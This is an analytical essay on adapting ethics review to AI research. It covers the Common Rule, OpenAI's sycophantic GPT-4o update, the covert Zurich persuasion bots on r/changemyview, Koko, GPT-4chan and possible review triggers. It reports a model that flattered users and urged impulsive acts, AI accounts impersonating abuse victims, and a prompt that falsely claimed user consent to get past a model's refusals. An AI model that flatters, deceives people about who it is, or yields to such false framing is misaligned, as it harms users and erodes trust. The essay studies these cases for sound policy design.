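# Adapting Research Ethics Review to AI Deployment and Frontier Model Research

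## What ethics review is and why most AI work falls outside it

In ethics review, people who are not running a project examine it and decide whether its risks to others are acceptable and on what conditions. This is routine in medicine and the social sciences. A university researcher who wants to test a drug on patients or interview prisoners submits a plan to a committee and waits for its decision before starting. The committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in most other countries.

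AI developers mostly work without ethics review. US research regulations do not require a company to seek an ethics committee's approval before it changes the personality of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, or trains a model more capable than any before it. This is partly because the rules apply mainly to federally funded research. The rules are also designed to protect the people whom researchers study, and most of the people AI might harm are not being studied.

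### What a review board does

In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left poor Black men in Alabama without treatment for syphilis to watch the disease progress. The outcry over such abuses led to the Belmont Report of 1979, and a regulation called the Common Rule made the report's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice binding policy (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021).

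The Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021) requires a review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to supply information. The board may consult specialists, who cannot vote, so a hospital board that doesn't understand a machine-learning study can ask an engineer for help.

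Researchers tell the board what participants will do and see, what could go wrong, and how the team will limit those risks. The board can then approve the study, require changes or reject it, and it must give written reasons for a rejection. According to Bernstein and colleagues, boards rarely reject a study outright; when they don't approve one, they usually send comments for the researchers to answer. For many studies of no more than minimal risk (roughly, the risks of daily life or a routine check-up), a single experienced member can approve the plan, but only the full board can reject it. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it hasn't.

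Four criteria do most of the work:

- **Risk.** The researchers must keep risks to subjects as low as sound design allows.
- **Benefit.** The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge expected.
- **Consent.** Subjects must agree, knowing what a reasonable person would want to know, unless the board finds grounds for a waiver.
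- **Fair selection.** The choice of subjects must be equitable, with particular care over children, prisoners and others open to pressure.

Where appropriate, the board also checks that the team will protect privacy and monitor the data for signs of harm. After approving a study, the board must approve changes before researchers make them, reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and can halt a study that has caused unexpected serious harm.

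### Three tests for coverage

All this applies only to work that meets three conditions.

1. The activity is *research*, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".
2. It involves a *human subject*, a living person about whom the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.
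3. A federal department conducts the research, pays for it or otherwise regulates it, and has acted to apply the Common Rule to it.

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbot personalities its users prefer. It gives the new one to a small random group, leaves everyone else on the old one, tells nobody, and compares the results. Engineers call this an A/B test, and it is ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. Before launching an update, OpenAI would test it on a small number of users and look at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred, and their usage patterns.

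The company will probably say the test is not research, because it wants to decide which version to ship, and a finding about its own product need not generalize to anything. Hospitals make a similar distinction for quality improvement, meaning systematic changes to a local service, which usually falls outside research rules. But the distinction is hard to draw here, because the same data could help answer whether people grow attached to a flattering machine, which is a general question about people. Since the definition depends on what the investigation was *designed* to do, much depends on what the company intended.

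The second condition is easier to meet. If the test is research at all, its users are very likely human subjects. They are living people, and intervention under the Common Rule includes manipulating a subject's environment for research purposes. A chatbot's manner is plausibly part of that environment, and conversations tied to an account may well be identifiable private information.

The example fails the third condition, so it falls outside the Common Rule whatever the answers to the first two. The company is spending its own money, and no federal department has applied the rule to tests of consumer chatbots. The company may still submit the test to a review board, but it has no duty to.

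### The same company with and without a board

OpenAI provides an unusually close comparison because it was involved in both kinds of experiment in the spring of 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the researchers asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a voice instructed to be more emotionally engaging, and to one of three kinds of conversation, so the trial was also, at least in part, a test of chatbot personalities. OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from an outside board, WCG IRB, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The participants gave explicit consent and received $100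 for completing the study.

The two experiments also differed in what they measured. Fang and colleagues tracked loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month worse on all four measures. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, so heavy use may be a result of these problems as well as a cause.

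The product test a month later had no such measures. OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had started validating users' doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Some of the company's expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the A/B results looked good and the company relied on them. The Decoder, summarizing New York Times reporting, described the favored version as the one that brought users back more often, and said the team responsible for the model's tone had given a warning. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

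If the third condition had been met and the company had accepted that it was doing research, an IRB would have had to review the plan. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless behavioral experiments on adults, but only if the subjects agree in advance, and these users had not. The board would have asked about consent, about minors and people in distress, and about how the company would notice if the new personality was harming someone. The last question seems the most valuable because it addresses the missing measurements.

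The board might still have said yes, since IRBs do approve uncomfortable chatbot studies. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), one group of participants believed they were talking to another person when it was a chatbot. A board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to everyone at the end.

A bigger gap is that the Common Rule covers studies, and a launch is not a study. Even if the rule bound every company in the country, it would have covered the A/B test, which involved a small number of users, but not the launch, which reached everyone. Anyone who wants a committee to review launches has to design that process separately.

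### AI research without human subjects

Much academic AI research is federally funded, but most of it stays outside IRB review because it doesn't meet the second condition, involving human subjects. Bernstein and colleagues write that boards such as those at their own university, Stanford, treat work as outside human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behavior. Training a model, probing its internals or measuring its skill at hacking involves no human subject in the legal sense. Research using datasets of real people's words and faces often avoids review too, because the Common Rule exempts the reuse of publicly available information.

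The people who label data for AI systems are a borderline case. A worker who marks which of two answers is more polite is interacting with the researchers, but the resulting information could be about the worker or about the answers. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) cites earlier work by Shmueli and colleagues, who found it often unclear whether such workers meet the US definition of a human subject. Of the papers using crowdsourced labor at three major language-processing conferences, 17% mentioned payment, and fewer mentioned an IRB.

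Ethics review is uneven even in AI research that clearly involves human participants. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) examined papers that collected new data from such participants. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 53.6% of these papers published in 2021 and 2022 reported independent ethical review. At AAAI, another large AI conference, 9.9% did from 2021 to 2023. Some papers that reported no review may have had one or been validly exempt, and the figures are several years old. But such a wide gap between two conferences in the same field suggests that local habits matter a lot.

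A review board can interpret "human subject" more broadly. In August 2025 the University of Washington issued guidance for medical AI studies based on a revised interpretation of the term. Some projects using de-identified records now need review when they previously did not, because someone could re-identify the patients. This protects the people whose records are in the dataset, but does much less for other people the finished system will affect.

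### Harm to subjects and harm to society

Those other people are bystanders. A system or experiment affects them even though they don't use it and didn't enroll in anything. The approval criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations cover only risks to subjects. The regulations do mention risks to "others" in the duty to report unanticipated problems, but by then the study is under way.

The regulation explicitly states that a board weighing risks and benefits "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and gives effects on public policy as an example. The Justice Department's codification of the rule, in the government's online eCFR, contains the same sentence.

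So the importance of the knowledge counts in a study's favor, but the harm somebody might later do with it does not count against the study. One example is a classifier meant to tell from a photograph whether someone is gay. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) lists this sort of research among the controversial projects that have passed institutional ethics review. A board can ask whether the researchers obtained the photographs properly and stored them safely, and they may have done both. But the serious danger is to people outside the dataset who live under a government that would like to have such a tool. The board is supposed to leave that danger out because it is a long-range effect of applying the knowledge.

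Most of the harms that worry AI researchers have the same structure. Bernstein and colleagues mention disinformation, lower wages, and unequal treatment by police and hospitals. For frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached), the concerns also include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In each case the people harmed are outside the study, and the harm comes later, when somebody uses the result. These people aren't subjects, so it would make little difference if the clause didn't strictly apply to a released model, which is arguably a product and not "knowledge".

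There are sensible reasons for the clause. A board that can judge a consent form is not especially qualified to predict how a technology will affect the labor market, and letting it speculate about distant consequences could allow it to block unpopular research. Critics already accuse IRBs of "ethics creep", the spread of review to more activities without matching gains in protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants committees to consider wider effects, but it also found that members are often unpaid and short of time and training, and that broad social harms are hard for any single committee to predict. Deleting the clause would give these committees a job that most of them cannot currently do.

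The US government is not moving to extend the Common Rule to AI companies or to harms beyond the research subjects. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the US health department (HHS) wrote that it was considering revising the rule to reduce burdens and expand exemptions for some low-risk research. It mentioned neither extension. Gill (2026), who strongly opposes the change, reported in the newsletter article *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that the proposal was still unpublished on September 20, 2026.

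### Where reformers would put a new review

Most proposals therefore leave the IRB as it is and add a second review at another point of control. Companies are the obvious place because they run product tests and decide on launches. Microsoft's research division has had an ethics review program since 2013 that considers communities as well as individuals. Funders can withhold money until a review is complete, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does for one AI grant program. Conferences can require an account of a paper's likely effects on society, a requirement NeurIPS introduced, but by then the research is finished. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) contrasts this requirement with the IRB's concern for direct effects on subjects. A statute could bind companies regardless of how they are funded, and the Common Rule allows this because it does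 not displace state or foreign laws that give subjects more protection. National boards would review the few projects whose dangers are too great for a local committee to judge.

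## Covert AI experiments on online communities and the review they received

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum without telling its users. The accounts argued with users about politics, religion and sexual violence, and some claimed to be rape survivors or trauma counselors. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project about seven months before it started, so the case is more useful to people designing ethics reviews than the many AI experiments that no committee sees.

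### The experiment on r/changemyview

The forum r/changemyview has almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion, other people try to change their mind, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. The forum's rules ban bots and undisclosed AI text.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software selected new posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. Language models drafted sixteen replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a delay of at least ten minutes.

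In the generic condition, the models were given only the post. In the personalized condition, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the "community aligned" condition, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas.

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
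|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, but this estimate may be too high. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later missing from the forum, which left 478. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, dropping those posts inflated the AI rates.

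A bigger problem is that the accounts misrepresented who was writing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) studied 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. It used a language model to label them and found that 43% claimed an identity for the writer and 65% appealed to personal experience. A poster who awarded a delta may have been persuaded by a good argument or by made-up personal details. The archive doesn't record which condition each comment came from, so outsiders can't work out how much the false claims added to persuasion in each condition.

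In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the invented people, including a counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One account wrote in the first person about being a victim of statutory rape at 15. The researchers said they had manually reviewed every comment, so presumably a person read that one and approved it, which suggests that their definition of "harmful" didn't cover impersonating a victim.

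404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the prompt that the researchers used to profile posters. In it, they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The researchers probably included the false statement to prevent a refusal, since AI companies train their models to refuse some invasive requests.

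### What the ethics committee saw and advised

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The Reddit experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussion, and the only one to use AI bots.

It isn't clear how much of the final design the committee saw. The researchers told the moderators about a provision that lets a group apply before it has fully defined each study. The moderators thought this invited abuse. The provision is at least a poor fit for a project in which one of four studies is far riskier than the rest.

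The committee did notice the risk. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and made three recommendations:

- The researchers should justify their approach better.
- They should inform participants as much as possible.
- They should comply fully with the platform's rules.

The study could not have followed the third recommendation and gone ahead as planned, because the forum bans undisclosed AI and the moderators say they would have refused permission. The committee recommended a condition that the experiment could not meet, but did not tell the researchers not to run it. That would have been harder if the committee had been required to approve or reject the plan.

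The University of Zurich told Retraction Watch that its ethics committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Yet the researchers wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. A reader used to American review boards would take this approval to mean much more than it did.

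According to the moderators, the committee had authorized arguments based on values, but the researchers then switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. Under the Common Rule, a board must approve a change like this before it is made. The change was serious because it introduced the profiling of individual posters. By the researchers' own figures, the personalized comments won deltas 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, a difference well within the margin of error. Nobody could have known this in advance, but a committee could have asked whether the study needed the profiling.

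It is also unclear which institution was responsible for the study. The University of Zurich told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that nobody at the university was working on it while it ran. That may be right, although the university also gave the principal investigator a formal warning. If the university's account is right, no institution was overseeing the experiment while the accounts were posting.

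### What happened after disclosure

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after they had collected the data. The moderators filed a complaint with the university. They asked for an apology, a review of how the study was approved, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum's users. They also asked it to advise against publication.

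The faculty's ethics commission replied that it had investigated carefully and that the principal investigator had received a warning. It promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. But it said it had no legal authority to block publication and didn't want to. It argued that the project yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

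The moderators published all this on April 26. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. By April 29 the university had said that the researchers had decided not to publish. The researchers later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

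The university knew the main facts when its internal process ended in a warning and a defense of publication. The researchers gave up the paper within days of the public finding out about the experiment. The moderators had wanted non-publication as a deterrent, but it is only a partial one because copies of the abstract still circulate and other researchers, including Jaidka and Ahmed, cite it.

### Was the deception necessary, and who did it harm?

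The researchers argued that the forum was an ethical setting for the experiment because people go there to ask for arguments against their own views. They admitted breaking the rules but said the topic was important enough to justify it. They also said the deception was essential (The Atlantic, *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’*, 2025). A malicious actor would not disclose that its accounts were bots, so a study that did would measure something else.

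The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum without experimenting on anyone.

They also said research on personalized persuasion already existed. The researchers have a point, since a downloaded copy can't show whether a live poster would change their mind. But Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding fits earlier laboratory results, so the gain from deceiving people looks smaller.

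The two sides also meant different things by harm. The researchers told the university that the bot "did little harm", which may be true for most individual posters, who argued with a machine about topics like pit bulls or rent and thought it was a person. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent could be low risk, and said the forum's reaction was evidence of harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell asked whether people would still trust that they were debating humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

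Gilbert's objection matters most for the design of a review because the damage she describes is to the forum as a whole, including people who never read a bot comment. A committee that adds up the risks to each subject can miss it. Giving the Zurich committee a veto might therefore not have been enough. Even a US board can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies, and one that looked only at individual posters might have agreed with Zurich that the risks were minimal. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include community consultation and a ban on impersonation, either of which would have caught this study.

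Forums may cooperate when researchers consult them. The r/changemyview moderators pointed to a list of studies they had helped with and said they were happy to supply data to researchers who approached them first.

### Koko and GPT-4chan

Two earlier deployments had no committee approval. In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer support service Koko, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Volunteers could edit or discard the model's drafts. Morris reported that these messages arrived faster and got higher ratings than ones written by humans alone. Koko withdrew the feature anyway, because Morris felt that simulated empathy was empty.

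Many readers took the announcement to mean that people in distress had learned only afterwards that a machine was involved. Morris disputed this and said there had been no deception. An earlier review would have settled the question, because a committee would have asked to see exactly what users were told. It would also have asked what happened when a volunteer approved a bad reply to someone who was suicidal. Koko's experiment was easier to defend than the Zurich team's in one respect, because a human volunteer approved each message and was really offering support.

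In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, created GPT-4chan by training an open language model on several years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He then used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 times on the same board. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, said that no human research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Hundreds of other researchers signed a statement condemning it.

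Kilcher treated the project largely as a prank and didn't need a university, a grant or a conference to carry it out, so review tied to any of these would not have reached him. Only Hugging Face, where he had shared the model, had some control, and it cut off downloads after the bots had posted. The likely victims also fell outside the usual idea of a research subject, because they were bystanders from the groups the bots insulted, not the board's users, whom the bots deceived.

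### Covert persuasion in 2026

Some researchers have since studied hidden persuasion without using someone else's forum. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever it could fit the topic into the conversation.

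The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the covert group never came across the topic.

The participants didn't know the chatbot's goal, but they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation, because forewarned people may be harder to persuade. The experiment also answers a somewhat different question from the Zurich one, since people on r/changemyview are asking for an argument. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that research on covert persuasion in realistic conditions requires people who don't know they are being studied.

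The review boards at Yale and Columbia both found this study exempt. An exemption is lighter than approval because the reviewers agree only that a study fits a category to which most of the Common Rule's requirements don't apply. The boards' decision is easier to defend because the participants had signed up and no outside community had to host the experiment, though it may seem surprising that a study involving two months of covert political persuasion qualified.

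Another project concealed less from its participants and received more review. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked to either a person or an AI without being told which. A departmental ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute approved the research, as did the Research Assurance Board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

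### Three failures that need different remedies

Koko and GPT-4chan had no ethics review. Stronger university committees would not help in such cases, because neither project was required to submit to one. Such cases need a review requirement based on what is done to people online, regardless of who does it, and a body with the authority to enforce it.

The committee that reviewed the Zurich study identified the main problems in April 2024, but the researchers were free to carry on. The obvious remedy is to make the committee's conditions binding. The university's promise of a "stricter review process" doesn't clearly do this. Coordinating with forums would be an improvement, but researchers could still ignore the committee's advice.

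The Zurich researchers also added profiling after the committee had reviewed their plan. Even a binding decision on the original plan would not have covered the profiling unless the researchers had been required to return with changes. Such changes are common in field experiments. Velez and colleagues, for example, added economic news and suggested topics to their service partway through because too few people were encountering the covert arguments. A sensible rule would allow small adjustments but send a change such as profiling back to the committee. Someone would also need to check for changes. The Zurich committee apparently relied on the researchers to report the profiling, which they did not do.

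### Commercial bots on the same forums

Academics face less strict rules than the contrast with companies might suggest. Zurich's rules did not bind its researchers, and much academic work on Reddit never mentions ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the papers it examined used a term such as "institutional review board". Most such research only analyzes existing posts, though, which is much less intrusive than arguing with the people who wrote them.

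A marketing firm could run the Zurich experiment, with the same false identities, without an ethics committee seeing the plan. The firm would still be breaking Reddit's rules, and perhaps the law. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's policies require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system, and that the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative techniques. But nobody can enforce these rules until someone discovers a violation. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, says industry is likely running many more unethical experiments with even less oversight. It gives no count, and one would be hard to get because companies have no reason to volunteer it.

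Covert AI experiments are difficult to discover, even for the platform. The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active when the Zurich team came forward. Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms of service, but Lee said the company had not known about the experiment. According to the researchers, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. The public learned about the study because the researchers disclosed it, as their study plan required.

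This discourages disclosure, because academics who disclose a covert experiment can lose their paper and their reputation, while a company that keeps quiet will probably lose only a few accounts. Harsher penalties for academics would widen that gap. The Coalition instead wants regulators to require transparency about digital experiments on the public, whether scientists or companies run them. Reddit told Marketplace for *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) that it was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human. Verification could stop both research teams and marketing firms, but it wouldn't require either to justify their experiments.

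## Deciding which AI activities need review

If a review process is to cover a marketing firm's forum bots as well as the Zurich team's, its designers have to choose triggers, the stated features of a project that make review compulsory. A bad trigger can miss a dangerous project or send a harmless one to a committee.

### Seven candidate triggers

*Contact with people* is the possible trigger closest to existing law. A project would need review if an AI system talks to people or changes something they experience, regardless of who funds it. This would cover the chatbot experiments that the Common Rule does not cover. But it would also cover the tests that software companies routinely run on their users, many of which are as minor as rewording a menu. It would not cover projects that involve no contact with people, including the training of a frontier model.

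*Deception* is a narrower criterion for review. People who don't know that they are in an experiment, or that they are talking to a machine, can't protect themselves by leaving. Under this criterion, the Zurich team would have had to declare the rape survivors and counselors it invented. But a literal version would also cover the Oxford persuasion study, whose participants agreed to talk to a partner without knowing whether it was human. And it would miss a chatbot that is open about being a machine but makes lonely users dependent on it.

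Making effects on bystanders a trigger for review would cover harms that IRBs do not consider. It would also cover nearly everything else, since most useful technology affects bystanders. The trigger becomes workable if it applies only where someone can name the group at risk, such as the members of a forum or the owners of the computers that a system could reach. However, it would then miss diffuse harms such as disinformation.

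An *agent able to act on the live internet* can harm people outside the project. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, so it may mistakenly send emails, make purchases or attack a server that it wrongly treats as part of a test. Developers usually know in advance whether a system will have internet access, so this trigger for review is easy to apply. But web browsing is now an ordinary product feature, so the trigger needs a second condition, perhaps that the agent has hacking tools or that the developer has turned off its safeguards. It would still miss an agent that gets out of a test environment its developer wrongly believed was sealed.

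Biology has a precedent for requiring review when research creates or measures a dangerous capability. A United States government policy covers "dual use research of concern" and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It applies to research on biological agents and toxins that could threaten public health, agriculture or national security, even if the research has no human subjects. But it covers only certain federally funded work, so an AI policy with the same limit would miss most frontier developers.

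A more awkward problem with the "measuring" half is that it would delay safety evaluators, since people usually measure a danger to reduce it. A company that never tested its model for bioweapons skills would never trigger a review.

A *training threshold* can use compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The developer has to plan this in advance, so a committee could act before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A more efficient method can produce the same abilities with less compute, and a small amount of extra training can add a dangerous skill to an existing model. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a committee could use this threshold to decide whether training continues or a launch goes ahead, but not whether training begins.

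The last candidate trigger is the *irreversible release of model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. The developer can't recall it, so review before release is the last chance to prevent harm. The trigger is also hard to evade, because anyone can see that a model has been released. It would needlessly flag the many small models that add nothing to what people can already download, so it makes sense to combine it with a capability threshold.

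### Method, risk and the people affected

Deception, internet access, compute and weight release are facts about a project's method, so the team can say whether each applies before starting, and an outsider can check the answer. But method triggers cover only the methods somebody thought of. A rule about bots that post on forums misses bots that send private messages, and a team that wants to avoid review can redesign the project around the rule. Method triggers also flag harmless versions of a listed method, such as a psychologist concealing a study's hypothesis for ten minutes.

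A risk trigger, such as dangerous capability, targets the harm itself and can cover methods nobody has listed. But the team that wants to go ahead is usually the one that estimates the risk, before the committee meets. The Zurich researchers thought their bot did little harm, so under a rule that sent only risky studies to review, they could sincerely have rated their study "low risk" and proceeded without review.

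The Common Rule's human subject test depends on who is affected. It protects specific people, who have a strong claim to a say in what happens to them, but it doesn't cover anyone outside the study. Extending it to all bystanders would require review of too many activities.

Method triggers are probably best used to decide who must fill in a short form. Someone outside the team can then judge the risk and decide how much review the project needs. This keeps the team from clearing its own project, but it also produces many forms about harmless projects. China similarly lists activities that need a second examination by experts, though only for the most sensitive work.

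Some people who work on AI safety would count AI systems among those affected, and propose an IRB-like policy for experiments on models in case the models have interests that matter morally. Under one tentative version, which could be a voluntary company policy, researchers would avoid causing models needless distress, watch for signs that a model wanted to stop, and perhaps let it refuse a small share of experiments. They would also avoid making false offers of deals, so that a future AI with its own goals would have some reason to trust a real offer. The main objection is that this policy would obstruct safety research. Many tests work only if the model believes that a fake situation is real, and a model with bad intentions would have most reason to refuse the experiments most likely to expose them. Since nobody knows whether current models have any welfare to protect, a general right to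 refuse seems hard to justify, while monitoring for distress would interfere with research much less.

### Screening forms that hospitals already use

Medical researchers have developed the most advanced practical screening tools. The MRCT Center, which works on clinical trial policy, produced its *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) through a task force it ran with WCG, the company whose board approved the OpenAI and MIT trial. The framework is a decision tree for IRB reviewers. Reviewers first check whether the activity is research and whether it involves human subjects, as the Common Rule defines those terms. If either answer is no, the review generally ends there. Otherwise, they check whether the AI is the treatment under study or only helps with administration, such as transcribing interviews. If it is the treatment, they look at what the research team knows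 about the algorithm, whether anyone has analyzed its risks, whether the study is exempt, and whether the study carries more than minimal risk.

These questions are useful for an AI study that an IRB already covers. But none of the seven triggers can bring in a project that fails the first two tests, so the decision tree would exclude a cyber evaluation or a weight release at the start.

The framework also sorts projects by maturity. In the *discovery* stage, a team explores data and early algorithms. In *translation*, it validates the system's performance, and in *deployment*, it uses the system in care. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a three-stage model in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* that matches review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. They argue that AI shifts risk from individual research subjects to the larger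 populations affected by its decisions. They mention no trial of the model in their abstract.

A project's maturity is a sensible guide to when a tumor detector needs review, since the detector can't hurt a patient until a doctor uses it, but it works less well for a frontier model. The developer may discover a dangerous ability during training, when the project is still formally immature, and an agent under test can damage a stranger's computer before anyone deploys it.

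The US Department of Veterans Affairs has piloted a screening form at sites in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. The form, presented in *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023), adds eight questions to IRB applications. Applicants describe how well the training data represent the intended population, what the AI will decide or recommend, and whether the consent process mentions it. If the AI's decisions affect participants, applicants also state whether it informs human decisions, drives them under human oversight, or acts without oversight.

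The pilot's one detailed case concerned a blood test for lung cancer. The board asked about AI because the term "AI" appeared in the names of both the sponsor and the project. After several rounds of correspondence, the board learned that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site and tried another, where the project also closed. Makridis and colleagues count this as a success because the questions exposed how little the sponsor had explained. That may be fair, but the trigger still produced a false alarm, since the label "AI" was almost useless for judging the study's risk.

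The other evidence is thin. Reviewers said they liked the questions, and the Kansas City board used them on four of its seven AI studies. The paper concludes that the questions speed up review, but it reports no review times and has no comparison group. It also doesn't show that the questions prevented harm to patients.

A newer form at Emory University is more selective. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) explains it from an expert reviewer's perspective, not as official university policy. The form separates conventional machine learning from advanced AI. For advanced AI, applicants state, among other things, whether the model keeps learning during the study, whether they are training it on identifiable health records, and who will see its outputs. An AI problem matters to the IRB only if it affects participants and could change what the board requires or decides. For example,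 a chatbot that gives a participant made-up advice about cancer may be a safety problem, while a fixed model that mislabels tumors on old scans is mainly a scientific problem.

According to Huang, an AI expert should usually look at a study when:

- participants talk to generative AI that has no fixed script;
- AI influences diagnosis, treatment, eligibility or safety;
- AI can act autonomously, or reach clinical systems or sensitive data, in ways that could affect participants or escape human oversight;
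- the team will distribute a model that may reveal the identifiable information used to train it.

The form includes versions of three of the seven triggers: contact with people, autonomous action and the release of a model. But it covers release because the model may have memorized a patient's records, not because a stranger might use it to plan an attack. A company could borrow the form's two-step design but would have to replace "participants" with a wider group.

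### Eight activities and the triggers that would catch them

The table applies the triggers to eight common activities. Its middle column applies the Common Rule as it stands. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. In a biology uplift trial, researchers test whether access to a model makes people better at biological tasks with dangerous uses.

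| Activity | Would a US IRB see it today? | Trigger that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | No. It has no human subjects. | None, unless it measures a dangerous capability |
| Paid red-teaming | Rarely. A company usually pays, and the data are mostly about the model. | Contact with people; dangerous capability if testers seek weapons advice |
| Forum persuasion study | Yes if federally funded; no if a company pays | Deception; contact with people; bystanders |
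| Companion chatbot A/B test | No, if a company pays | Contact with people |
| Cyber evaluation with internet access | No. It has no human subjects. | Live internet; dangerous capability; bystanders |
| Biology uplift trial with novices | Yes if federally funded; otherwise only if the team asks | Contact with people; dangerous capability |
| Frontier training run | No. It has no human subjects. | Compute or capability threshold |
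| Open-weight release | No. A release is not a study. | Irreversible release |

An IRB would normally have to review only two of the eight activities, and only when they are federally funded. No single trigger for review works well either. Requiring review for contact with people would cover four activities but miss the cyber evaluation, the training run and the release, each of which could harm far more people than a chatbot test. Adding triggers for live internet access, training above a set threshold and the release of model weights would cover everything except the offline benchmark.

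Exempting most benchmarks from review seems right, because a model answering questions on an isolated computer affects nobody and developers run such tests constantly. A benchmark on handling viruses is a harder case, since its questions and answers might teach someone how to handle them, but a check on how the team stores and publishes this material would probably be enough.

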